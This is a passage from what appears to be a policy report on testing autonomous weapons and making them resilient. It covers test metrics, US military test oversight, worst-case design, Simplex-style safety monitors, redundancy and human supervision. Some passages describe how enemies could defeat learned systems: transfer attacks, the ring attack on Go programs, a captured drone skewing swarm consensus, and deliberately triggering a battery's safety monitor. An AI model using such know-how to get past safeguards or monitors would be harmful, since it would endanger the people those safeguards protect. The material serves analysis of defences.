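False alarms also limit how useful detectors are. If one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 90 percent of these but also flags 5 percent of familiar inputs, fewer than 2 percent of its alarms will be correct, and crews would soon ignore it.

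Testers also need to compare how the whole weapon performs with and without the detector, not just score the detector itself. Deglurkar and colleagues argue that a measure of uncertainty has meaning only in relation to what the rest of the system does with it. A warning that makes a drone circle and look again may prevent a mistaken strike, but the same warning is useless if the drone's planning software ignores it or if the weapon is a missile two seconds from impact.

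### Measuring recovery as well as success

A system that barely recovers from every disturbance can have the same success rate as one that recovers easily. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026), by researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, proposes measures that tell the two apart. The researchers tested ten methods for controlling household robots, many of them built around language models, on 400 simulated tasks such as finding and carrying objects. They disturbed the surroundings, the objects and the wording of the instructions.

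Recovery cost measures rebound. At each step $t$ between a disruption and the return to acceptable progress, the researchers compare the robot's planning effort, movement and risk with normal values for that stage of the task, and combine the excess into one number $g_t$. The cost is

$$C=\frac{1}{W}\sum_t\frac{\Delta\tau_t}{\tau^*_t}\,g_t,$$

where $\Delta\tau_t$ is the time the step takes, $\tau^*_t$ the normal time and $W$ the normal amount of work remaining. If a robot with 10 units of work left spends four steps recovering, each twice as long as normal with $g_t=3$, its recovery cost is $4\times2\times3/10=2.4$.

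To measure stability, the researchers slightly change the instructions or conditions and record how much the robot's progress fluctuates relative to the size of the change. The score is the largest value they find, and lower is better. To measure graceful extensibility, they raise the severity of stress $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 and compare progress, completion, recovery, stability and safety with minimum acceptable levels. A method's stress capacity is the highest $\lambda$ at which the average of its weakest results is still acceptable. The table shows six of the ten methods.

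| Method | Tasks completed successfully | Recovery cost | Instability | Stress capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoPAL | 55.8% | 11.9 | 0.302 | 0.85 |
| Reflexion | 56.3% | 57.3 | 0.299 | 0.66 |
| SMART-LLM | 55.7% | 28.2 | 0.339 | 0.40 |
| InnerMono | 49.5% | 43.5 | 0.149 | 0.53 |
| AgentEvolver | 48.8% | 19.2 | 0.264 | 0.21 |
| CycleVLA | 22.2% | 35.5 | 0.400 | 0.72 |

CoPAL and Reflexion succeed almost equally often, but Reflexion uses nearly five times as many resources to recover. No method is best on every measure. Across all ten methods, success rate and stress capacity are almost uncorrelated (about −0.05), so the better performers tended to be neither more nor less fragile. Ten methods are too few to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction, but the result does not support the view that performance and fragility must rise together.

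CycleVLA fails at more than three quarters of its tasks but still has a high stress capacity, so the minimum acceptable levels can't be very demanding. A buyer who looked only at stress capacity would prefer it to SMART-LLM, which succeeds two and a half times as often.

The researchers also tried to improve each property separately. Guidance that helped robots diagnose their own faults cut recovery cost by 43 percent, but task completion under stress fell from 0.887 to 0.819. A monitor that interrupted robots when they were stuck raised completion under stress from 0.833 to 0.917 but nearly tripled recovery cost. That increase may well be acceptable for a drone over a battlefield, but not for one with ten minutes of battery left.

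These measures come from a simulated home, and some rely on a language model to judge the robots' progress. The researchers have not yet checked whether the results hold for physical robots. They also left out sustained adaptability, because a single task is too short to show it. They use Woods's term graceful extensibility, but they chose the disturbances in advance from a fixed set, so stress capacity is closer to robustness.

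### How the US military tests AI

The American armed forces use two main kinds of test. Developmental tests check whether a system meets its specifications. In operational tests, ordinary troops use the system under conditions as realistic as possible. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers developmental tests, acknowledges that AI components lead to "unknown performance in untested scenarios".

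The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) contains the main rules for operational tests. It provides for an independent test set that developers never see and that shares no examples with the training data. The set must contain both familiar kinds of example and new ones from outside the training distribution, and it should grow over time. Testers get access to the training data to measure how much the test set differs from it. They examine the software inside the complete weapon, including how it responds to attempts to deceive it, and judge whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. After fielding, they help monitor whether incoming data have drifted from the test data and whether the weapon can return to an earlier version or a safer mode.

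In principle, this covers much of what the methods above can offer, and the manual also lists combinatorial testing. But the manual applies mainly to supervised learning, in which people supply the right answers, and it expressly excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. It therefore covers a vehicle recogniser but not a coordinator trained like the one in the firefighting experiment.

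*Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) reported in January 2025, before any staff cuts, that testers lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise for AI. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes live tests across all combat scenarios as "simply not feasible" and calls for more simulation, checked against physical trials. Technical scores are no substitute because, as the think tank CNAS (2025) points out, they may not match performance in operations. CNAS also recommends adapting the safety rules for tests to uncrewed systems, whose failures endanger fewer people. That could let testers push an aircraft until it crashes, which they would never do with a pilot on board.

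On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts at DOT&E, which Congress had created in 1983 after scandals over poorly tested weapons, including the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), civilian posts fell from 126, of which 20 were vacant, to 30. A GAO table of posts by area of work shows a partial recovery, with totals of 89 before the cuts, 30 just after them and 45 in January 2026, though it apparently leaves out some of the original posts. The number of weapon programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173, partly because the military had cancelled or merged some of them.

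GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concludes that the changes streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle. Some oversee weapons outside their expertise, and gaps have opened in electronic warfare, which includes the kind of jamming that defeated Excalibur. Staff also had trouble getting test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped. An August 2026 letter to Hegseth, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), cites GAO's audit as showing that by February the testing office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes in the "middle tier", a faster route for buying weapons. Staff fear that the services could use this route to avoid some operational tests.

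Hegseth called the functions he cut redundant and estimated savings of $300 million a year. Former officials quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) thought the office's second opinions might get worse but safety might not suffer. The services still run their own tests. GAO's warning that weapons may now reach troops with undocumented flaws is based largely on statements from the remaining staff, who have an interest in a larger office. But the workload is documented, and a smaller staff has less time to look for conditions that a programme's own testers have missed.

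Outsiders can check less than before because the office had removed all its public annual reports from its website by the end of July 2026, according to Terrill (2026) in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. The watchdog group POGO has put copies online. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, doubts that the Pentagon can always get the data it needs, because many of the AI systems are proprietary. Without a system's training data, testers can't tell how unfamiliar their test conditions are to the system. A separate Pentagon office for the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

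### A procedure for a weapon programme

Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests of autonomous weapons. To also gather evidence about unforeseen situations, a programme could take the following steps, preferably with testers who do not report to the developers.

1. Write down every assumption about the conditions of use, including running time, maintenance and what the enemy knows. Then suppose that each one is false and describe what would happen. Matthiesen and colleagues recommend this, and also warn that a strategy based mainly on a list of threats is unlikely to succeed. The step produces a better list of tests, but can't show that the list is complete.

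2. Run independent trials in the expected conditions and apply the $3/n$ rule. This puts an upper limit on the failure rate for that mix of situations and that version of the software.

3. Report the failure rate for each kind of situation separately, and calculate what share of new situations would push the total above the requirement. Commanders can then judge whether so small a change is likely, and can update the total when the mix changes.

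4. Raise each disturbance, and some combinations, until the weapon fails. The curves show where its limits are for those disturbances and whether a crew would notice it approaching them.

5. Give a search program, and a team playing the enemy, a copy of the weapon's software and enough time to beat it. Every failure they find is real in the simulator and needs a check on the real weapon. If they find none, the programme learns roughly how much effort an enemy with the same tools would need.

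6. Stage surprises that neither the developers nor the crew know about, and include the maintainers and programmers in the exercise. Measure how long they take to notice the problem, to make the weapon safe and to field a correction. This is the only step that tests the resilience of the whole organisation, though only against surprises that the testers could invent.

7. After fielding, record what the weapon encounters and compare it with the test conditions. Repeat the relevant steps after every software update, new sensor or change in enemy tactics. The records can show that the tests no longer match the war, provided that commanders allow data recorders on their weapons.

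## Which design choices make a system more resilient, and what do they cost?

Engineers who expect a weapon to meet conditions they did not plan for can make it less dependent on their forecast, give it something simpler to fall back on, hold something in reserve or change it after delivery. Each of these options reduces performance, adds weight or requires more money or time, and some create new weaknesses.

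### Designing for the least favourable forecast

In worst-case design, a designer replaces the single model of conditions with a set of plausible ones. Let $\Theta$ be that set and $L(d,\theta)$ the expected loss of design $d$ under condition $\theta$. The designer then looks for

$$d^*=\arg\min_d\,\max_{\theta\in\Theta}L(d,\theta).$$

Suppose the defender who split a budget between missile and drone defence on a forecast of 0.9 for a missile attack now learns from intelligence officers only that the probability lies between 0.7 and 0.95. For any split that favours missile defence, the expected loss is highest at 0.7, where a drone attack on the thinner defence is most likely. To guard against that case, the defender uses the best split for 0.7, which is about 0.60 to 0.40 instead of 0.75 to 0.25. If the original forecast of 0.9 is right, the expected loss is 1.74 instead of 1.60, an increase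 of about 9 percent. If the probabilities are reversed, the loss is 2.44 instead of 3.73.

The design is guaranteed only to keep the expected loss below about 1.92 within the officers' range of 0.7 to 0.95. The reversed forecast lies outside that range, so the second improvement was not guaranteed. Still, the two results roughly imply that the cautious split does better on average if the chance of a reversed forecast is more than about 10 percent.

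The performance given up for protection is usually called the price of robustness, after Bertsimas and Sim's *The Price of Robustness* (2004). Older methods protected a plan against every uncertain number taking its worst value at once, which is safe but sacrifices a lot of performance. Bertsimas and Sim let the planner choose how many numbers going wrong together the plan should withstand. In one of their examples, a planner packs items of uncertain weight under a weight limit. Complete protection against overloading reduced the load's value by 5.5 percent, but a reduction of about 1.5 percent was enough to cut the chance of overloading from about a half to below 1 percent. This result depends on errors being independent and as likely to help as to hurt. A jammer pushes many weapons off course at once, so a military planner may need something closer to complete protection.

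Giving up even a little performance for resilience can lose a battle. In Lanchester's square law, a simple model of two forces shooting at each other, a force's strength is the rate at which each unit kills multiplied by the square of the number of units. If two forces of equal size fight to the end and one kills 9 percent more slowly, that side is wiped out while 30 percent of the other survives. Real battles rarely go on that long, but a force designed for every conceivable surprise could still lose to one designed for the likely ones.

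A simulation of delivery drones shows both the benefit and the drawback of assuming the worst navigation error. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) tested software that had learned to keep drones apart using accurate satellite positions. In the test, an adversary could falsify positions by up to 60 metres along each axis and speeds by up to 2 metres per second. About 65 drones flew crossing routes in each run and could avoid each other only by changing speed. A filter assumed the worst error within a set limit and gave the software adjusted data, in which each pair of drones was closer together and approaching faster than the received data indicated.

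Averaged over all levels of interference, the filter cut near-collisions from 0.24 to 0.02 per run. With a perfect signal, however, they rose from 0.02 to 0.08. That is six more near-collisions in 100 runs, which could be chance, but an even more pessimistic filter also did worse than no filter when the signal was good. A filter that assumed only a tenth of the maximum error gave little protection once the real error reached a quarter of the maximum. The drones also slow down earlier and more often than they need to, and Zongo and Wei did not measure how much flight time this adds.

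The setting that worked best assumed 70 percent of the maximum error, but it still reduced near-collisions from 0.67 to 0.08 per run when the error was at its maximum. Protection can therefore extend somewhat beyond the disturbances a designer planned for, at least when they are larger but of the same kind, but it does not extend to other kinds. For example, the filter treats the drones' headings as correct, so an adversary who could falsify them might make a head-on approach look like a harmless crossing.

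*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025), a conceptual paper without experiments, argues that worst-case tests of this kind make "unmodeled risks part of the design". That seems too strong, because a designer who hardens a drone against false position data gives the enemy a reason to attack its compass instead. Some of the fragility may therefore move to another part of the drone rather than disappear.

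### Training in many simulated worlds

In domain randomisation, engineers train a learning system in a simulator and randomly vary the light, textures, weights, friction and delays between runs. They hope that the real world will then look to the system like one more variation.

Training of this kind usually minimises the average loss over the simulated worlds rather than the largest loss. If the defender treats every missile probability between 0.7 and 0.95 as equally likely, the best split is about 0.68 to 0.32. The expected loss is then 1.63 if the original forecast is right and 3.00 if it is reversed. Compared with worst-case design, the defender loses less if the forecast is right but more if it is reversed.

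OpenAI measured this trade-off in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), in which a robot hand turned a block to one requested position after another. A controller trained without variation typically failed on the real hand before completing a single turn, while one trained with variation typically completed 13 in a row. To do well in simulation, the second controller needed about 100 years of simulated practice instead of three, or roughly 50 hours of computing instead of an hour and a half. The firefighting coordinator trained on two regions lost no measurable performance in either. Adding variety to training may therefore mostly require more computing time, which costs little compared with aircraft.

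Training across varied conditions can also reduce performance in the field if the system can't detect which conditions it is in. A drone that has trained in everything from still air to a gale, but can't estimate the wind, has to stay as far from the trees on a calm day as in a storm. The robot hand's controller had a memory, so it could use the block's recent movements to infer how the hand was behaving and adjust.

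Randomising a simulator's parameters protects against errors in their values, but not against effects the simulator leaves out. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes a way to warn a test pilot a quarter of a second before an aircraft becomes unsafe. The researchers simulated many versions of an aircraft, drawing its unknown properties from a known range, and built the warning system from the results. If the real aircraft's properties lie outside that range, or it behaves in a way that the researchers' linear model can't reproduce, the simulated flights are a poor guide to its behaviour.

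This gap is likely to be wide for weapons because an engineer can measure the friction of a robot's fingers but not the strength of a jammer the enemy hasn't switched on yet. The shortage of validated threat models therefore limits training as well as testing.

### A simple controller behind the complicated one

Engineers can also assume that the main algorithm will sometimes fail and design the system to limit the damage. In the Simplex architecture, a complicated controller runs the machine as long as a monitor finds that a simpler, verified controller could still take over safely.

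Sha explains the idea in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with two programs that sort a list. One is slow but proven correct, while the other is fast and too complex to verify. A checker accepts the fast program's answer if it arrives on time and the list is in order. Otherwise the slow program sorts the list, so the result is always correct and usually fast.

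A flight command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to establish that a particular turn is the right one. The monitor therefore checks only whether the aircraft would still be recoverable afterwards. Suppose a drone flies at 30 metres per second towards a boundary it must not cross, and its fallback is to brake at 5 metres per second squared. Braking takes

$$\frac{v^2}{2a}=\frac{30^2}{2\times5}=90\ \text{metres},$$

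and a reaction time of half a second adds 15, so the monitor has to switch at 105 metres or earlier. If battle damage reduces the braking to 4 metres per second squared, the drone needs 127.5 metres and crosses the boundary by 22.5. The complicated controller can no longer cause that failure by itself, but an error in the monitor's model of braking can.

The fallback also limits what the main controller may do. Sha cites the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated control software has a backup based on control laws from the older 747. To keep the backup useful, the aircraft should fly only in ways that the older laws could handle. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the fallback need not do the same job as the main controller. This makes the fallback easier to verify, but the mission often ends when it takes over. Phan, Grosu and colleagues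 point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) that the fallback in the traditional version then keeps control for good, while their own version can return control to the main controller. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification of the fallback with checks during operation. In its case study of groups of F-16s, neural networks sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the checks prevented collisions.

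#### Evidence from fighter aircraft

The best operational evidence comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, on the F-16. It predicts the aircraft's path, and if a crash is imminent it rolls the wings level and pulls up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a May 2016 incident in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

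Air Combat Command, part of the US Air Force, reports 1,670 automatic recoveries in testing without a failure. If the recoveries were independent, this would support a failure rate of at most about 0.2 percent in the tested conditions. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The main controller in all these cases was a human pilot, so the record is evidence that the monitor and the fallback work, but it doesn't show how often an AI pilot would need them.

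The designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Auto GCAS therefore waits until about a second and a half before a recovery would be too late, and it does nothing during landing, aerial refuelling or very slow flight. A more cautious system would have covered more situations, but it might have protected pilots less because they could have switched it off.

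A newer kind of monitor takes over gradually. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested one on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, in September 2024. The command sent to the aircraft was

$$u=(1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}}+\lambda\,u_{\text{backup}},$$

where $\lambda$ rises from almost 0 far from a limit to 1 at the limit. The backup manoeuvre was a level turn through 180 degrees. A human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, acceleration and position, and the system passed all 14 tests. Fourteen successes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 19 percent, by the rule for clean records given earlier.

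The aircraft exceeded its acceleration limits by fractions of a g because its actuators were more complicated than those in the model. The system also intervened well before the altitude floor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against it. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bobbing by taking more control away from the pilot, but chose not to.

Overriding a learned controller can also fail to help. In their drone simulation, Zongo and Wei tried a filter that used the same pessimistic picture of the traffic to replace unsafe commands, instead of passing that picture to the controller. It produced no measurable improvement. They think the filter, which looked one second ahead, interrupted manoeuvres that the controller had learned to perform over many seconds. They add that a filter on commands can still come with a formal guarantee, which a certification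 authority may require.

#### When no fallback is safe

Hobbs and colleagues note that a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop when its software fails, as a car usually can, and suggest flying in a safe circle as the fallback. Over enemy territory, circling makes the aircraft an easy target. An air-defence battery has a similar problem. Holding fire protects friendly aircraft but exposes the base to missiles, while firing automatically protects the base but endangers friendly aircraft. The fallback can also be to let a human decide, if there is time.

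An enemy may trigger the fallback on purpose. Suppose a battery stops 80 percent of missiles when it fires, but its monitor wrongly keeps it from firing in 10 percent of attacks. The battery then stops 72 percent of missiles overall. If the enemy learns to trigger the monitor in half of all attacks, the battery stops only 40 percent, and the enemy has not had to defeat the main algorithm.

Simplex also works only for properties that a simple program can check, such as altitude, speed, distance from a boundary and the number of shots fired. It can't check whether a vehicle is a tank, because no simple, verified program can recognise tanks, which is why the system needs a neural network. A monitor can keep a weapon inside an agreed area and time window, which limits the harm from a mistaken label but doesn't correct the label.

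### Diversity and reserves

If two sensors each fail 10 percent of the time and do so independently, both fail together only 1 percent of the time. Suppose instead that a fifth of each sensor's failures have a cause that affects both, such as fog. The probability that both fail is then

$$0.02+0.08^2\approx0.026,$$

and a third sensor of the same kind lowers it only to about 0.021. Almost everything left is common-cause failure, which more copies can't reduce. A different kind of sensor can, at a price in weight, money and power. The drones in Zongo and Wei's simulation took their headings from compasses and inertial sensors, which is why satellite jamming left the headings alone. To guard against false headings as well, the researchers suggest adding cameras that track the drone's own movement.

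Using diverse software adds less resilience than one might expect. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 programmers separately write software to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. In a million tests, two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times, far more often than if their failures had been independent. Some parts of the problem were hard, and different programmers made mistakes in the same places. Learned systems have a similar weakness. Bagchi and colleagues describe how an attacker can train their own model by querying the target, find inputs that fool it, and expect many of them to fool the target too. The ring attack also beat Go programs from several developers.

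Using different algorithms within a fleet can be worthwhile even if it lowers performance at first. Suppose 100 drones each attack one target using algorithm A, which hits 80 percent of targets until the enemy finds a disguise that cuts this to 5 percent. If half the drones use algorithm B instead, which hits 70 percent and isn't fooled by that disguise, the fleet scores 75 hits instead of 80 at first and 37.5 instead of 5 afterwards. But the force has to test, maintain and train crews for two algorithms, and this extra work doesn't help if the disguise fools both.

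Splitting a fixed development budget among several programs can make a system less reliable. Suppose one program would be wrong 1 percent of the time, while three programs, each built with a third of the effort, would each be wrong 3 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong only about 0.3 percent of the time. But if one input in 100 causes two of the three to fail together, the vote is no better than the one good program. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on a 2001 paper by Sha, gives Sha's conclusion that a simple, reliable core matters more than the degree of diversity.

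A swarm of drones that agree on a position by exchanging estimates has no central computer for the enemy to destroy, but Bagchi and colleagues warn that this reliance on neighbours lets an attacker reach the whole network through a few members. In the simplest scheme, each drone repeatedly averages its own estimate with its neighbours', so one captured drone that keeps reporting the same false position will eventually pull all the others' estimates to it. Some schemes discard extreme reports, but they also discard an accurate report from a single drone when all the others are wrong.

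A reserve is different because the defender doesn't have to decide in advance how to use it. Suppose the defender commits 60 percent of the budget to missile defence and 20 percent to drone defence, and holds back 20 percent until the attack begins. If the reserve could move instantly and work as well as specialised equipment, the expected loss would fall to 1.38, below that of the tuned design. The table compares the other designs with a more realistic reserve, whose general-purpose equipment is half as effective as specialised equipment. The last column assumes a third kind of attack, which nobody had listed and against which only the reserve helps.

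| Design | Loss if the forecast is right | Loss if it is reversed | Loss from an unlisted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the forecast | 1.60 | 3.73 | Unlimited |
| Average over the range 0.7 to 0.95 | 1.63 | 3.00 | Unlimited |
| Worst case over the same range | 1.74 | 2.44 | Unlimited |
| One fifth in reserve, half as effective | 1.62 | 3.14 | 10 |

Worst-case design gives better protection from a reversed forecast when the attack is on the list. Only the reserve helps against an attack that isn't on the list, and a loss of 10 is still terrible. The reserve also has to be general enough to help and close enough to arrive in time. An enemy who can fake an attack may draw it to the wrong place first.

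### Learning and updating in the field

All the choices so far fix the design before anything unexpected happens. A system that keeps learning can respond to the conditions it meets, but Matthiesen and colleagues warn that this is dangerous. The system has to try things to find out what works in changed conditions, and some of them will fail. In their example, a communication network tries an unreliable setting during disaster relief and loses the connection at a critical moment.

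Faster computers don't remove this drawback, because the system has to wait for the results of its actions. It needs roughly 100 trials of each tactic to tell one that works 60 percent of the time from one that works 40 percent of the time. With drones that explode on their targets, that comparison uses up 200 drones, and somebody has to find out which of them hit. Matthiesen and colleagues expect systems that learn causes instead of correlations to need fewer trials. They also concede that large language models may already handle many unanticipated events, but doubt that the models can handle the most extreme ones.

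Adding a safety monitor to a learning system can limit its mistakes, but the two may interfere with each other even if each might pass its tests alone. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a drone controller that adapts in flight while a filter keeps the aircraft within its limits. When the filter changed a command, the aircraft no longer followed the reference that the learning part tries to match. Without a correction, the learning part adapted to the difference as if it were its own error, increasing its adjustments until they reached preset bounds, which could make the aircraft less stable. The researchers solved the problem by including the filter's changes in the reference.

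Armies can avoid experiments in combat by having programmers retrain the software at home and send out updates. This keeps people in charge of what changes, but earlier tests and the crews' experience apply to the old version. Even if an update cuts a recogniser's error rate from 5 to 4 percent, the new version could make all of its errors in cases that the old one got right. Programmers can rerun those cases, but this reveals new errors only in situations they have on file.

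Hobbs and colleagues point out that a monitor doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so engineers can replace the controller without verifying the safety limits again. This works for limits such as altitude, but it doesn't help with a new recogniser, because the monitor can't check the recogniser's labels. Phan and colleagues also retrain the neural controller while the fallback is in control, which they tried on a ground rover and an artificial pancreas.

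An update that reaches every copy at once can also cause a common-cause failure. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The company then promised to release updates in stages. A force could do the same by sending new targeting software to a tenth of its drones first and keeping the old version on the rest.

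Staged release takes time, and in war the enemy uses that time. For the fragile weapon described earlier, which averages 54 percent hits with two-week updates, adding a week of trials to each update lowers the average to about 49 percent. Skipping the trials would lower it by about as much if one update in ten were useless until the next one arrived. A force whose updates fail less often than that may do better to release them at once, unless a bad update could also make the weapon strike the wrong people.

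## Can human supervision and rules of use make a fragile system acceptable?

A weapon that mistakes trucks for missile launchers does far less harm if someone stops it after its first shot than if it keeps firing. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, argued in 2016 that militaries should consider how long a failing system runs before a person corrects it, as well as how often it fails. Scharre calls the harm it can do in that time its "damage potential."

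### How much harm before someone stops it?

Damage potential depends on the warhead, the rate of fire, the ammunition on board, the range and the time until correction. For $N$ copies with the same flaw, it is roughly

$$H=N\,h\,\min(M,\;r\,t),$$

where $h$ is the harm from one wrong strike, $r$ the number of wrong strikes per minute, $t$ the minutes until someone intervenes and $M$ the number of shots each copy carries. Suppose a drone with six missiles attacks a wrong target every five minutes. A supervisor who stops it after ten minutes limits the damage to two wrong strikes. If the drone has no radio link, it makes six. With 20 such drones in the air, the totals are 40 and 120.

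Scharre compares four weapons that hunt enemy radars. All four could use the same sensor and targeting algorithm, and so make the same mistakes.

| Weapon | Time in the air | Wrong targets one copy can hit |
|---|---|---|
| HARM missile, fired at a known or likely radar | About 4.5 minutes | 1 |
| Harpy, which circles until it finds a radar | Over 2.5 hours | 1 |
| Drone that asks before each shot (hypothetical) | Hours | Only those its operator approves |
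| Drone that decides alone (hypothetical) | 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

A force can stop launching these weapons once it learns of a flaw, but it may be unable to recall those already in the air. At one launch every five minutes, up to 30 Harpys could be searching when the force discovers the flaw, compared with a single HARM. A rule that limits flight time therefore reduces the damage without improving the algorithm, but the weapon will also find fewer real targets.

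### A hundred drones with one flaw

Suppose each of 100 identical drones has a 2 percent chance of failing on a mission. If the failures are independent, the force loses two drones on average, and the chance of losing ten or more is about 1 in 29,000. If every failure has a common cause, so that either all the drones fail or none do, the average loss is still two, but the force has a 2 percent chance of losing all 100. If only a tenth of each drone's failure risk comes from a common cause, the chance of losing them all is still 1 in 500.

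Testers can't distinguish these cases by trying one drone at a time, because each drone fails 2 percent of the time in all of them. They have to fly many drones together or look for causes of failure that the drones share.

Scharre's example of a shared cause is the F-22 fighter's first deployment to the Pacific. Eight aircraft lost their onboard computer systems at the same time when they crossed the International Date Line. Nobody had found the problem in testing, even though the date line was well known. The pilots got back by following their tanker aircraft.

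People also make mistakes, but Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would make exactly the same mistake at the same time. This variety in their errors only partly protects an army against mass failure, because soldiers share orders, training and intelligence. For example, the outdated coordinates that reportedly led to the strike on the school in Minab would have misled any crew that received them.

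### Are some accidents unavoidable?

A supervisor has to understand a failure before correcting it. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some systems people can't do this in time. Their parts interact in ways nobody planned, which he called interactive complexity, and faults spread before anyone can step in, which he called tight coupling. Perrow called accidents in these systems "normal" because they result from the system's structure, though they may be rare.

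Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which Scharre retells. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. The backup cooling didn't work because someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. Then a relief valve stuck open and its indicator failed. All this took 13 seconds. The control room had some 2,000 alarms, and the operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one.

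Perrow saw no good way to organise the people in charge of a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. Its complexity calls for operators who are free to improvise, but its tight coupling leaves time only for drilled responses under central control.

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied to Perrow with studies of organisations that ran dangerous technology with few serious accidents. On American aircraft carriers, they found that decisions followed rank in quiet periods, but when the flight deck was busy they moved to whoever knew most about the problem, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. Crews trained constantly, checked each other's work and could report their own mistakes without punishment. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories with the record of American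 nuclear weapons. There had been no accidental detonation, but Sagan found a series of close calls that fitted Perrow's theory better.

Part of this disagreement is about rates. Scharre, following Perrow, calls failures in complex systems inevitable over a long enough time, but that is true of anything with a failure rate above zero. A failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per mission has a 63 percent chance of happening at least once in 10,000 missions. If the probability is 1 in a million, the chance over the same number of missions is 1 percent. Perrow's theory doesn't predict the rate for a given weapon, and good organisation can clearly change it.

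The carrier studies are also only a partial guide to war. Carrier crews land aircraft thousands of times a year and nobody is trying to deceive them, whereas an air-defence crew may have no experience of a real mass attack when one comes. The carrier crews' habits would probably help most with known hazards, such as the clock fault at Dhahran.

### What a supervisor can notice

On September 26, 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was supposed to report the attack to his superiors. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles and reported a malfunction instead. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as launches. Petrov used knowledge that was not built into the warning system, and people can contribute such knowledge when a situation is new.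 His case is famous because he was right, so it can't be used to estimate how often people would be.

Scharre's other example is from the war over Kosovo in 1999. The crew of an American F-15E was steering a bomb towards a suspected radar site in Serbia, using a camera in the bomb's nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clear enough to show what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the bomb into an empty field. A review of the recording found a church and no radar.

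The officer had a picture to check against the coordinates and somewhere safe to send the bomb. Many supervisors have neither. Suppose targeting software is wrong in 2 percent of cases. If a supervisor with a separate camera catches nine in ten mistakes, errors remain in 0.2 percent of cases. A supervisor who sees little except the software's own label might approve 95 percent of the mistakes, leaving errors in 1.9 percent of cases. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had approved the software's wrong identification.

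Even so, Scharre argues that crews and commanders kept the Patriot failures of 2003 from becoming much worse because they could stop the system once they saw that something was wrong. In training, batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft, so it is plausible, though untestable, that a version nobody could stop would have shot down more of them.

Sometimes human supervisors have too little time to judge each target. Suppose a missile appears 60 seconds before impact and an interceptor needs 20 seconds to reach it. The crew has 40 seconds to decide, or four seconds per missile if ten arrive at once. The American C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, simplifies the decision. Its software marks areas around friendly aircraft where it must not fire, and a person only confirms that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way.

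People also lose practice at tasks that machines normally do. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots recognised the loss of airspeed readings within 11 seconds, while the aircraft was still flying normally. They then made a series of errors that caused the aircraft to stall, and all 228 people on board died. A fallback to human control therefore needs people who still practise flying or shooting without the software.

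In 2016 Scharre could also point to chess, where teams of humans and computers beat computers alone. Chess programs have since improved so much that a human partner adds very little. But the rules of chess never change, so this is weak evidence against human supervision in war. The Go experiments are more relevant, because the ring attack beat a superhuman program but people find it easy enough to counter once they have seen it.

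### When every machine asks for help at once

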